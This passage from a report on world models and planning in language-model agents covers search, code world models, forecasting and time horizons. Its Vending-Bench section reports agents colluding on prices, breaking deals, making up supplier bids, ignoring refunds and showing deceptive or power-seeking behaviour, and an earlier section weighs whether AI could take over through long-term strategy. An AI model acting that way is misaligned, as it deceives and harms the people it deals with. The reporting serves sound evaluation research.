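| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 36 → 45% | 26 → 26% | 13 → 12% | 2 → 0% | 20 → 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 59 → 58% | 36 → 32% | 49 → 39% | 0 → 2% | 40 → 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 61 → 45% | 38 → 37% | 41 → 32% | 0 → 0% | 37 → 33% |

Access to perfect predictions lowered the average success of six models. The abstract reports a drop of up to 5%, but Llama 4 Maverick's average success fell by 8 points, and the largest Qwen model's success on FrozenLake fell by 16.

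The GPT-5 models were the exception, with average gains of one or two points. GPT-5 did clearly better on FrozenLake and Sokoban, where one bad move can make the task impossible. The published usage rates imply 64 episodes of each task, so GPT-5 had eight extra successes on FrozenLake and five on Sokoban. Some of that could be luck.

The abstract also reports that some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. Average use was that low only in a separate set of tests, where the models answered questions about pictures and the simulator was a video generator. Five of the nine models used it that rarely, and GPT-5 never did. Accuracy barely changed, as one would expect when most models rarely used the tool.

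Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predictions. In the four interactive tasks, the agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. The researchers used GPT-4o to help label the reasons for success and failure, so the breakdown is approximate. Agents that called the simulator more often also failed more often, though harder episodes may have prompted more calls.

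When Qian and colleagues told agents to simulate every action before taking it, average performance fell in all four tasks, by more than when simulation was optional. The agents still had to choose which action to simulate and interpret the result. In their algorithm, each simulation also starts from the current real state, so an agent can see where one action leads but can't simulate a sequence of actions.

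Correct predictions can help an agent when it doesn't have to ask for them. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Gemma 4 26B with no predictions, perfect predictions and noisy predictions. Perfect predictions made the agent more likely to choose the same action as a teacher, and noisy ones made it less likely. The test measured agreement with the teacher rather than completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much a perfect simulator would improve results over a long task.

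### Search with known transitions

Wang and colleagues added the search instead. Their main tests used questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts. Suppose a question asks in which country a film's director was born. The film's "country of production" link looks promising because it leads straight to a country, but the right path goes from the film to the director, then to the director's birthplace, then to the country.

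The agent knew where every link led, and each question came with a part of the network that contained a valid path to the answer. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing links, using Llama 3.1 models and versions of GPT-4o, all from 2024:

- taking the link with the best immediate score;
- beam search, which keeps several partial paths but ranks them by the same immediate scores;
- lookahead, which follows each option a short way before choosing;
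- FLARE, their own planner, which runs a fuller search.

FLARE works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a limited number of actions.
2. Monte Carlo tree search simulates what follows from them, three steps deep by default.
3. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores them, reusing the score of an earlier path if a new one is very similar.
4. The planner carries these scores back to the actions that began each path.
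5. The agent takes the best first action, then searches again from the new state.

The table shows average accuracy on three question sets, CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA. The last two columns show how often the agent's first step fell into a trap and how often the agent recovered after its first mistake. A trap is a link that scores well at first but leads to a bad result.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell into a trap | Recovered |
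|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Better search made up for a much weaker model. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the comparison, beat GPT-4o in five of six settings when Llama used FLARE and GPT-4o chose the step with the best immediate score. In the sixth, they were nearly level, at 58.1% and 58.2%.

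Wang and colleagues support these results with three propositions about worst cases. First, if an agent always takes the action with the higher immediate score, one can design a world where that action leads nowhere and the other leads to an arbitrarily large reward, so the agent's loss has no upper limit. Second, a beam search of fixed width can drop the right path at the first step. If it keeps five paths, for example, six high-scoring dead ends can push out the right one. Third, in some worlds every method based only on immediate scores earns nothing, but looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan.

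The propositions cover scores that take no account of the future. If the score were an accurate value function, taking the highest-scoring action would be the best policy, by the Bellman equation, and lookahead would be unnecessary. The failures therefore come as much from scoring as from search. Lookahead helps by replacing a poor estimate of what comes later with a simulation of it, but one step of lookahead doesn't help if the reward is further away.

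In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, ordinary step-by-step prompting succeeded 61.3% of the time and FLARE 77.8%. A version of tree search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, so replanning probably helped. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote out its reasoning but did no explicit search during the task, reached 77.4%, so training helped almost as much as planning on this game.

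These experiments suggest that an exact simulator helps when a separate procedure decides how to use it. In FLARE, a program makes the agent explore several options, compares their outcomes and carries the results back to the first choice. Qian and colleagues left those steps to the language model, even when they forced it to simulate. They suggest having the agent propose several possibilities and simulate each one, which would bring their setup closer to FLARE. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so a direct test would run a search like FLARE's on FrozenLake and Sokoban with the same exact simulators that Qian and colleagues used.

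### World models written as code

A language model can write a world model for a separate search procedure to use. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain language and records of five randomly played games. The model wrote a Python program to list the legal moves, work out the next position and detect the end of the game. The researchers turned the recorded moves into tests, and the model revised the program until the program passed them all or the model ran out of attempts.

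Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to play, running 1,000 simulations per move. Its opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly, and a second Monte Carlo tree search that used the exact rules. The results below are for five games without hidden information and count equal numbers of games as first and second player.

| Game | Wins against Gemini, out of 200 | Of these, forfeits by Gemini | Against search with exact rules |
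|---|---|---|---|
| Connect four | 200 | 3 | won 48.5%, lost 51.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | all draws |
| New variant of tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | won 62.5%, lost 37.5% |
| New variant of chess | 200 | 189 | won 33.5%, lost 30% |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | won 7.5%, lost 92.5% |

A player forfeited if it attempted an illegal move or failed to give a valid one in time, and the arena did not list the legal moves. The backgammon wins are therefore not evidence of how well either side plans. Connect four is a better test, since 197 of the 200 wins came from play rather than forfeits. Gemini understood the rules well enough to write a correct program, but played badly when it had to choose the moves itself.

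The program changed two things at once by applying the rules without error and making a large search possible. Lehrach and colleagues also replaced the search with a policy trained inside the same kind of program, and that policy lost all 200 games of Connect Four to the search. But it had trained only against an opponent that moved at random, so a better training opponent might have narrowed the gap.

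The paper reports that agents play about as well with rules written by a language model as with the exact rules. This is true for connect four but not for backgammon. The backgammon programs predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly, yet agents that searched with them lost more than nine in ten games to agents that searched with the exact rules. The language model had the most trouble writing a program for gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring. After 500 calls to the model, the programs still got more than a fifth of test transitions wrong, and agents using them forfeited 94% of their games against agents that searched with the exact rules.

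Later work applies this approach to smaller language models. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tree search can use such a program immediately if its rules are correct. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, examined how a program can pass its tests and still have incorrect rules.

One experiment used a small board game with an added rule that decides the winner by the remaining pieces when the game reaches its move limit. The rule settled only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without the rule could get every transition in the test sample right, and more than 98% of the positions that its own planner visited. But over 4,800 games, search with this program scored 40.4% against search with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the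 true rules.

If a random game triggers a rule with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ random test games all miss it is $(1-r)^N$. Multiplying by $c$, the loss in win rate from lacking the rule, gives the expected harm from testing on random games:

$$c\,(1-r)^N$$

Here $c$ is 0.091 and $r$ is 0.025. Five test games, the number of recorded games that Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss the rule 88% of the time, for an expected loss of 8 percentage points. A hundred games would miss it 8% of the time, for an expected loss below 1 percentage point.

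More test games can expose the problem without fixing it. Models from the GPT-5 family, including GPT-5.4, could turn a written rule into code but did not work out the missing rule from examples, even ones chosen to show it. In a separate game built to demonstrate a similar error, 2,000 random test games revealed nothing wrong with a program that lost every match. Replacing one of those random games with one played by a competent player exposed the fault.

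Aguilar Martín found no such gap in small games with complete rules. It appeared only in two games he designed, which show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. They are also a clear example of the mismatch Lambert and colleagues described, because the model is accurate on average but wrong where accuracy matters for planning.

### Predicting what a computer will do

Unlike games, which have short, complete rulebooks, office programs have no rulebook that covers every menu. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict the effects of actions on websites and desktop computers, using Qwen2.5-VL 72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

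In one test, three models were given the current screen and an action, and had to pick the true next screen from two options. They were right 77%, 81% and 86% of the time. A model that could identify the right screen in 72% of cases and guessed in the rest would also score 86%, so even the best of the three could make many errors over a long task.

In another test, three models wrote complete procedures for tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each procedure agreed with a tutorial. The models' agreement rates were 50%, 55% and 65%, and rose to 90%, 85% and 95% respectively when the models could consult relevant tutorials.

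Mei and colleagues conclude that language models predict short-term changes well but are unreliable over long horizons. The second test doesn't isolate prediction, because writing a procedure also involves choosing the steps. It used only 40 examples, and a model could score worse because it didn't know where a particular program keeps a command. The large gain from tutorials suggests that missing knowledge of this kind caused many of the failures.

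R-WoM retrieves tutorials and uses them to predict what each candidate action would lead to. The table shows success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on selected tasks from two benchmarks, OSWorld (desktop programs) and WebArena (websites).

| Agent | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorials or simulation | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Simulation only | 31.2% | 31.9% |
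| Simulation with tutorials (R-WoM) | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On OSWorld, tutorials alone didn't help and simulation alone helped a little, but the combination added 10 points. This resembles the first section's finding that improving either prediction or search helps only if the other is good enough. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining tutorials with simulation, because R-WoM, the combined system, also generates and ranks its imagined futures differently from the simulation-only system. On WebArena, the combined gain was no larger than the sum of the separate gains.

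Success also depended on how many steps ahead the agent imagined. Without tutorials, success stopped improving after about two steps and then declined, while with tutorials it improved up to about three. Better knowledge of the environment therefore made a slightly longer planning horizon useful, which is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' trade-off, but most computer tasks take far more than three steps.

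Mei and colleagues selected tasks for which tutorials existed. For other OSWorld tasks, they generated tutorials from recordings of earlier computer use, and R-WoM scored about 3.5 points higher than the plain agent. The gain was the same with Claude 3.7, 4 and 4.5 Sonnet, although the plain agent scored much higher with the newest model.

### Following a plan that is already there

An agent can also fail when it doesn't have to plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 37 and "grape" is −12, the total after both is 25. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed, and the sequence of words supplied the plan.

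Almost all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3 32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations for this decline by editing the record of earlier turns. When they filled it with correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the record's length caused part of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the record contains its own earlier ones. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost unaffected by a long but correct record, but they still did worse when it contained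 errors.

Removing the earlier turns from the record reduced self-conditioning. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models add many more numbers in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six steps at 80% accuracy. With it, the longest runs at that accuracy were 120 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. These models all date from 2025, and later ones may do considerably better.

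Sinha and colleagues treat these failures as errors of execution, separate from reasoning or planning. Someone who thinks prediction is the limit could instead describe them as errors in a rollout, which is the repeated use of a rule to predict the next state. In each turn, the model has a state (the total), an action (the word) and an exact rule for the next state. On this view, the experiment also shows that a language model can have an exact world model and still fail to run it for long.

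A few lines of code could do this task without error, and an agent with a calculator would need far fewer steps of its own. A run also fails after a single mistake, whereas a programmer can usually fix a typing error. Sinha and colleagues present success on the task as necessary but far from sufficient for reliable long-horizon work.

### What the agent can still see

Self-conditioning means that memory may limit an agent even when it has forgotten nothing. The agent may need to remember the goal and what it has learned, but do worse if every failed attempt stays in its context. The harness, the software around the model, selects what to keep, summarise or remove.

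Chen and colleagues separate three things that researchers often confuse. A long-horizon task takes many decisions, a long-context model can process a lot of text at once, and a system with long-term memory can still use information after many steps or in a later session. A short-context model can work on a long task if the harness keeps a good summary. Even a model with a very long context may start every session with no memory of the last one.

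ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from different companies alike. The same model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the text and other information it can draw on at each step).

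The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, but the difference between the two scores is more useful for finding the bottleneck. With the right context management, GPT-6 Astra could learn and solve almost all of these games without a separate world model or planner, so an inability to predict or plan can't explain most of its failures with the Standard harness. The two scores don't show which feature helped, or whether it helped by preserving useful information or by removing distractions. A better harness would also help less with a model that couldn't work out the games in the first place.

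### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this figure at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, gave an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

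According to the January table, the figure had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The agents managed this without the separate world model that LeCun asks for, though they may plan in their written reasoning.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the newest figure is better read as a lower bound than as a point on the curve. Chen and colleagues also caution that models from different periods are difficult to compare. Human working time also doesn't measure the number of decisions in a task, since an hour of debugging may involve hundreds and an hour spent waiting for a program to finish may involve one.

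A 50% success rate is also much too low for many purposes. If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate and had an even chance of finishing a 16-hour task, it would finish a 5-hour task about 80% of the time. It would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

As with rollouts, if one error ruins the task, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains in accuracy can therefore produce rapid growth in task length. For example, going from 100 steps to 200 at a 50% success rate requires raising per-step accuracy from 99.31% to 99.65%. Better predictions, better search, fewer slips in execution or a better harness could each produce that gain, and METR's estimates can't show which one did.

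## Long-term strategy in the open world

A bicycle maker that wants to double its market share in two years could cut prices, open shops abroad or develop a lighter frame. An AI agent running the company would need a world model and a planning algorithm, just as a robot in a maze does, but many of the assumptions made in the experiments so far would no longer hold.

The company has no simulator, so it can't open shops in Spain, watch them for a year, then return to the present and try the lighter frame instead. It also gets few trials: a manager who makes one such decision a year makes perhaps 30 in a career, while the planner that Gao and colleagues tested tried 9,000 candidates for a single plan. Other people also react to what the company does. If it cuts prices because it predicts that this will win customers, its rivals may cut theirs in response and make the prediction wrong. Conditions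 change too, so sales records from before a new tariff may be a poor guide to sales afterwards. The theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes fixed transition probabilities and an agent that can always get back to any state, and neither assumption holds here.

### How far ahead anyone can see

As calculated in the section on prediction, cutting a model's error rate by a factor of ten makes its usable rollouts about ten times longer if the errors are independent. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially, so better information lengthens usable rollouts much less.

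Let $e_0$ be the error in what the planner knows about the present, $T$ the time in which errors double, and $E$ the largest error the plan can tolerate. After time $t$ the error is $e_0\,2^{t/T}$, so the planner can see ahead for

$$t^* = T \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}$$

Knowing the present state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by $T\log_2 10$, or about $3.3\,T$, however precise the information was before. Suppose the bicycle maker's error doubles every month and its plan can tolerate an error of 20%. If it knows the present state of its market to within 1%, it can predict 4.3 months ahead. Knowing it to within 0.1% extends this to 7.6 months, and to within 0.01%, to 11 months. This limit applies even with a perfect world model, because the error is in the starting state.

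*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that weather forecasts become random about 15 days out. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for business or politics. The same article describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which the best forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If errors had doubled monthly, the best forecasters would have needed information about 250 times more precise to gain those 240 days. It seems more likely that errors on those questions grew more slowly, or that the best forecasters had better models.

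Some coarse quantities can also be predicted further ahead than the details. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. If 10,000 customers each have an even chance of buying a bicycle, the company can't predict what any one of them will do, but about 95% of the time it will sell between 4,900 and 5,100 bicycles. This range holds only if customers decide independently, and a recession would affect them all at once. The predictability of coarse quantities is a good argument for abstract world models like the ones LeCun proposes.

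An agent can also make the future more predictable by reacting to events as they happen. The hallway option in the four-room grid ended in the right place because its policy corrected each slip. A company that checks its sales every month can similarly adjust its orders. It may be able to predict fairly confidently that it will have enough stock at Christmas without knowing what it will have ordered in August.

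### Does skill at strategy pay?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that greater skill brings little advantage in long-term planning. They were answering the fear that an AI system could defeat humanity with strategies too deep for people to follow. They asked readers to imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expected the first firm to have little advantage, if any.

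Their main reason is that predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb. Beyond that point, neither more data nor more intelligence helps. An elaborate plan of moves and countermoves is then of little use, because the situations it prepares for probably won't arise. AI would have its greatest advantage in work that people can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software.

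Barak and Edelman also doubt that trial and error can teach long-term strategy. If an agent gets its reward only at the end, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, it will get through 100 steps about 0.6% of the time. AlphaZero could learn chess despite this problem because the game has few legal moves and a program can return to any position. They claim that AI's advantage would not be in planning, but they don't claim that a long-term planner is impossible to build.

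If they are right, the dispute over world models and search matters less for strategy, because improving either would soon stop helping. But their curve of how predictability falls with distance is a sketch, and they don't measure where companies or countries fall on it.

Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with longer horizons depend less on the kind of skill that AI would have in abundance. They base this on Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1, compared with 0.85 for the heads of companies with at least 250 employees, 0.7 for members of parliament and 0.6 for mayors.

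A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, disputed this, arguing that if chief executives also need charisma and luck, selecting for those qualities lowers their average test score, even if intelligence helps at every level. Barak and Edelman had anticipated part of this objection, and replied that companies pay chief executives so much that they would probably hire cleverer ones if it helped. But their table shows scores rising with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations for the heads of the smallest firms to 0.85 for the largest, which fits the commenter's explanation at least as well. Data on people cannot show what intelligence far beyond the human range would add.

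Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objected to the use of chaos theory. She wrote that its standard results concern systems that stay within a bounded set of states and eventually settle into a fixed long-run pattern, after which the starting state no longer matters. Wealth and technology are not bounded on the relevant scales, and their growth has not settled into a fixed pattern.

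Barak answered that the future has a predictable part, which a fairly simple baseline captures, and a chaotic part, which is noise in the long run. Complex rules tend to be more sensitive to noise, so simple rules do better. Suppose a company has 100 indicators, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. A rule based on whether most of them point up will nearly always be right despite a few errors, while one based on whether an odd number point up will be right only 57% of the time.

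Kosoy and Barak agree that something remains predictable, but they disagree about how much skill it takes to find it. A simple rule can be very hard to discover. Barak and Edelman point out that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, though undergraduates can now learn it. They argue from this that an AI adviser could explain its discoveries to people, which would keep the human-led firm competitive. But then superior intelligence would have improved long-term strategy, and the human-led firm would keep up because it had access to that intelligence.

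Another reader questioned whether long plans matter so much, since an AI system with no advantage at long-term planning could rely on short plans where it does have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman expect defenders to have powerful short-term tools too. A reader on Barak's blog objected that AI would need to find only one deep strategy that works, so a general tendency towards diminishing returns doesn't rule out the danger.

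### Do people work out their long-term plans?

Both sides compare AI with human planners, but people may do less long-term planning than it seems. On one view, most human long-term plans are habits learned from other people. A 25-year-old who starts paying into a pension has probably not compared several ways her next 40 years could go. She may have copied her colleagues, or she may think of herself as careful with money. She could hardly have learned the habit by trial and error, since the reward comes decades later. Over many generations, people copied the habits of those who did well, and the habits that survived look planned.

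In this report's terms, she follows a policy that her culture found by search, much as the chess transformer follows one learned from Stockfish's search. A language model trained on human writing could pick up many of the same habits without a world model that reaches decades ahead. Such a policy may fail when conditions change, for example if the pension system collapses. The evidence that people rely on such policies is mostly introspection, and some people clearly do work backwards from distant goals. A better test would give people a long task for which their culture has no ready-made plan.

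In *When Will AIs Develop Long-Term Planning?* (2023), a post on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey takes the more usual view that long-term planning is a general ability, and argues that it is probably hard to acquire. Few animals plan more than a few days ahead, and the exceptions, such as beavers building dams, seem to rely on specialised instincts. Children take years to learn to plan over months. McCluskey thinks the main obstacle is building causal models general enough for a wide variety of situations. Language models learn mostly from correlations in text, whereas children can push something and see what happens.

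This makes prediction the main difficulty, and McCluskey suggests that LeCun may have one of the best approaches to it. But the evidence from animals and children doesn't show that prediction is the main difficulty, since a child could also need years to learn self-control or to absorb the plans of the surrounding culture.

McCluskey also looked for planning in the AI systems of the time. One of them learned to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes human experts about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Its designers seem to have supplied the subgoals by rewarding it for each of the 11 items needed along the way. McCluskey judged that AI planned like a two-year-old but reasoned in other ways more like a four-year-old. METR's estimates of the length of tasks that agents can complete have since risen to at least 16 hours, still far short of the months he had in mind.

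### Forecasting as a test of world models

Forecasting tournaments test prediction almost separately from planning. Entrants estimate the probability of events, such as a company filing for a stock-market listing by a certain date, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. An AI forecaster may plan its research, but it does not try to bring about the event.

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), in which the forecasting platform Metaculus reviewed its own analyses up to May, reported that a team of professionals had beaten a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons. It also cast doubt on several claims that AI had caught up, because they relied on questions about past events, whose answers can leak into a bot's search results.

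The gap narrowed sharply in the next tournament. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professionals with a team of leading bots on 99 questions, using a score on which zero means equal accuracy. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, though the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

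ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was no longer distinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

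However, the human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that this is an extrapolation, not a direct comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

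Entrants can see the current market price when they answer the market questions. *The copier line* compared 527 entries with a forecaster that copies that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. A system can therefore score well on these questions by relying on the crowd's knowledge, even if its own world model is poor.

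A planner also needs to predict what will happen if it acts, which ordinary forecasting questions don't test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.

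Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose demand for bicycles is weak in half of all months, and the company cuts its price in 80% of the weak months but only 20% of the strong ones. A cut always adds 20 sales:

| | No price cut | Price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak month | 60 sales | 80 sales |
| Strong month | 100 sales | 120 sales |
| Average over the months when the company did this | 92 sales | 88 sales |

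The company sells less after a price cut than at other times, even though each cut raises sales above what they would have been without it. A forecaster who knows only whether the company cut its price is therefore right to predict fewer sales after a cut. But a planner that took this prediction as the effect of cutting prices would never cut them. The planner needs a causal forecast, which compares sales in the same month with and without the cut.

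Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can replay the same month under different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's solution is to use Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This would test causal prediction separately from planning, but only in a game that, unlike the real world, can be reset.

Forecasters also struggle when conditions change. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, perhaps because their usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past works badly in this field. The Metaculus Cup looks only about four months ahead, and AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them rigorously over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human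 judgement still has an edge in forecasts that far ahead.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with another such company, credits the recent gains mainly to research, since a language model can do in half an hour analysis that would take the forecaster a week. The essay suggests that working out how to use accurate forecasts in decisions may now be the harder problem, which would shift some of the difficulty from prediction to planning.

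### A year with a vending machine

Business simulations make an agent act on its predictions. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a language-model agent runs a vending-machine business. *AI swings from business smarts to paranoia*, an article in The Decoder, reported that some agents in the original version outperformed people while others spiralled into conspiracy theories. Andon Labs concluded that AI systems still lacked long-term coherence.

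Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. Some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that the top models earned a small fraction of what a skilled person could.

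In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This isn't comparable with the $63,000 estimate because that estimate is for a business without these rivals.

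TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench, but also made up supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. In a real business, these tactics could lead to lawsuits and drive customers away. If the simulation leaves out some of these consequences, part of the agent's profit resembles model exploitation.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls it a step forward in alignment but a step back in performance. It still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in those models. A model that refuses to lie to suppliers has fewer plans to choose from, so it can earn less even if it predicts and searches as well as one that lies. But Opus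 4.8 also coped poorly with adversarial agents, which could mean it predicted their behaviour badly.

The final balance therefore reflects prediction and planning together, along with memory, execution and what the agent is willing to do. But because the business is simulated, researchers could run oracle tests that a real company can't. They could tell the agent exactly how many drinks it would sell at each price, which would remove most of the uncertainty about customers and leave the planning to the agent. They could also give it the human strategy behind the $63,000 estimate. If it still finished the year far below that figure, the main problem would be carrying out the plan.
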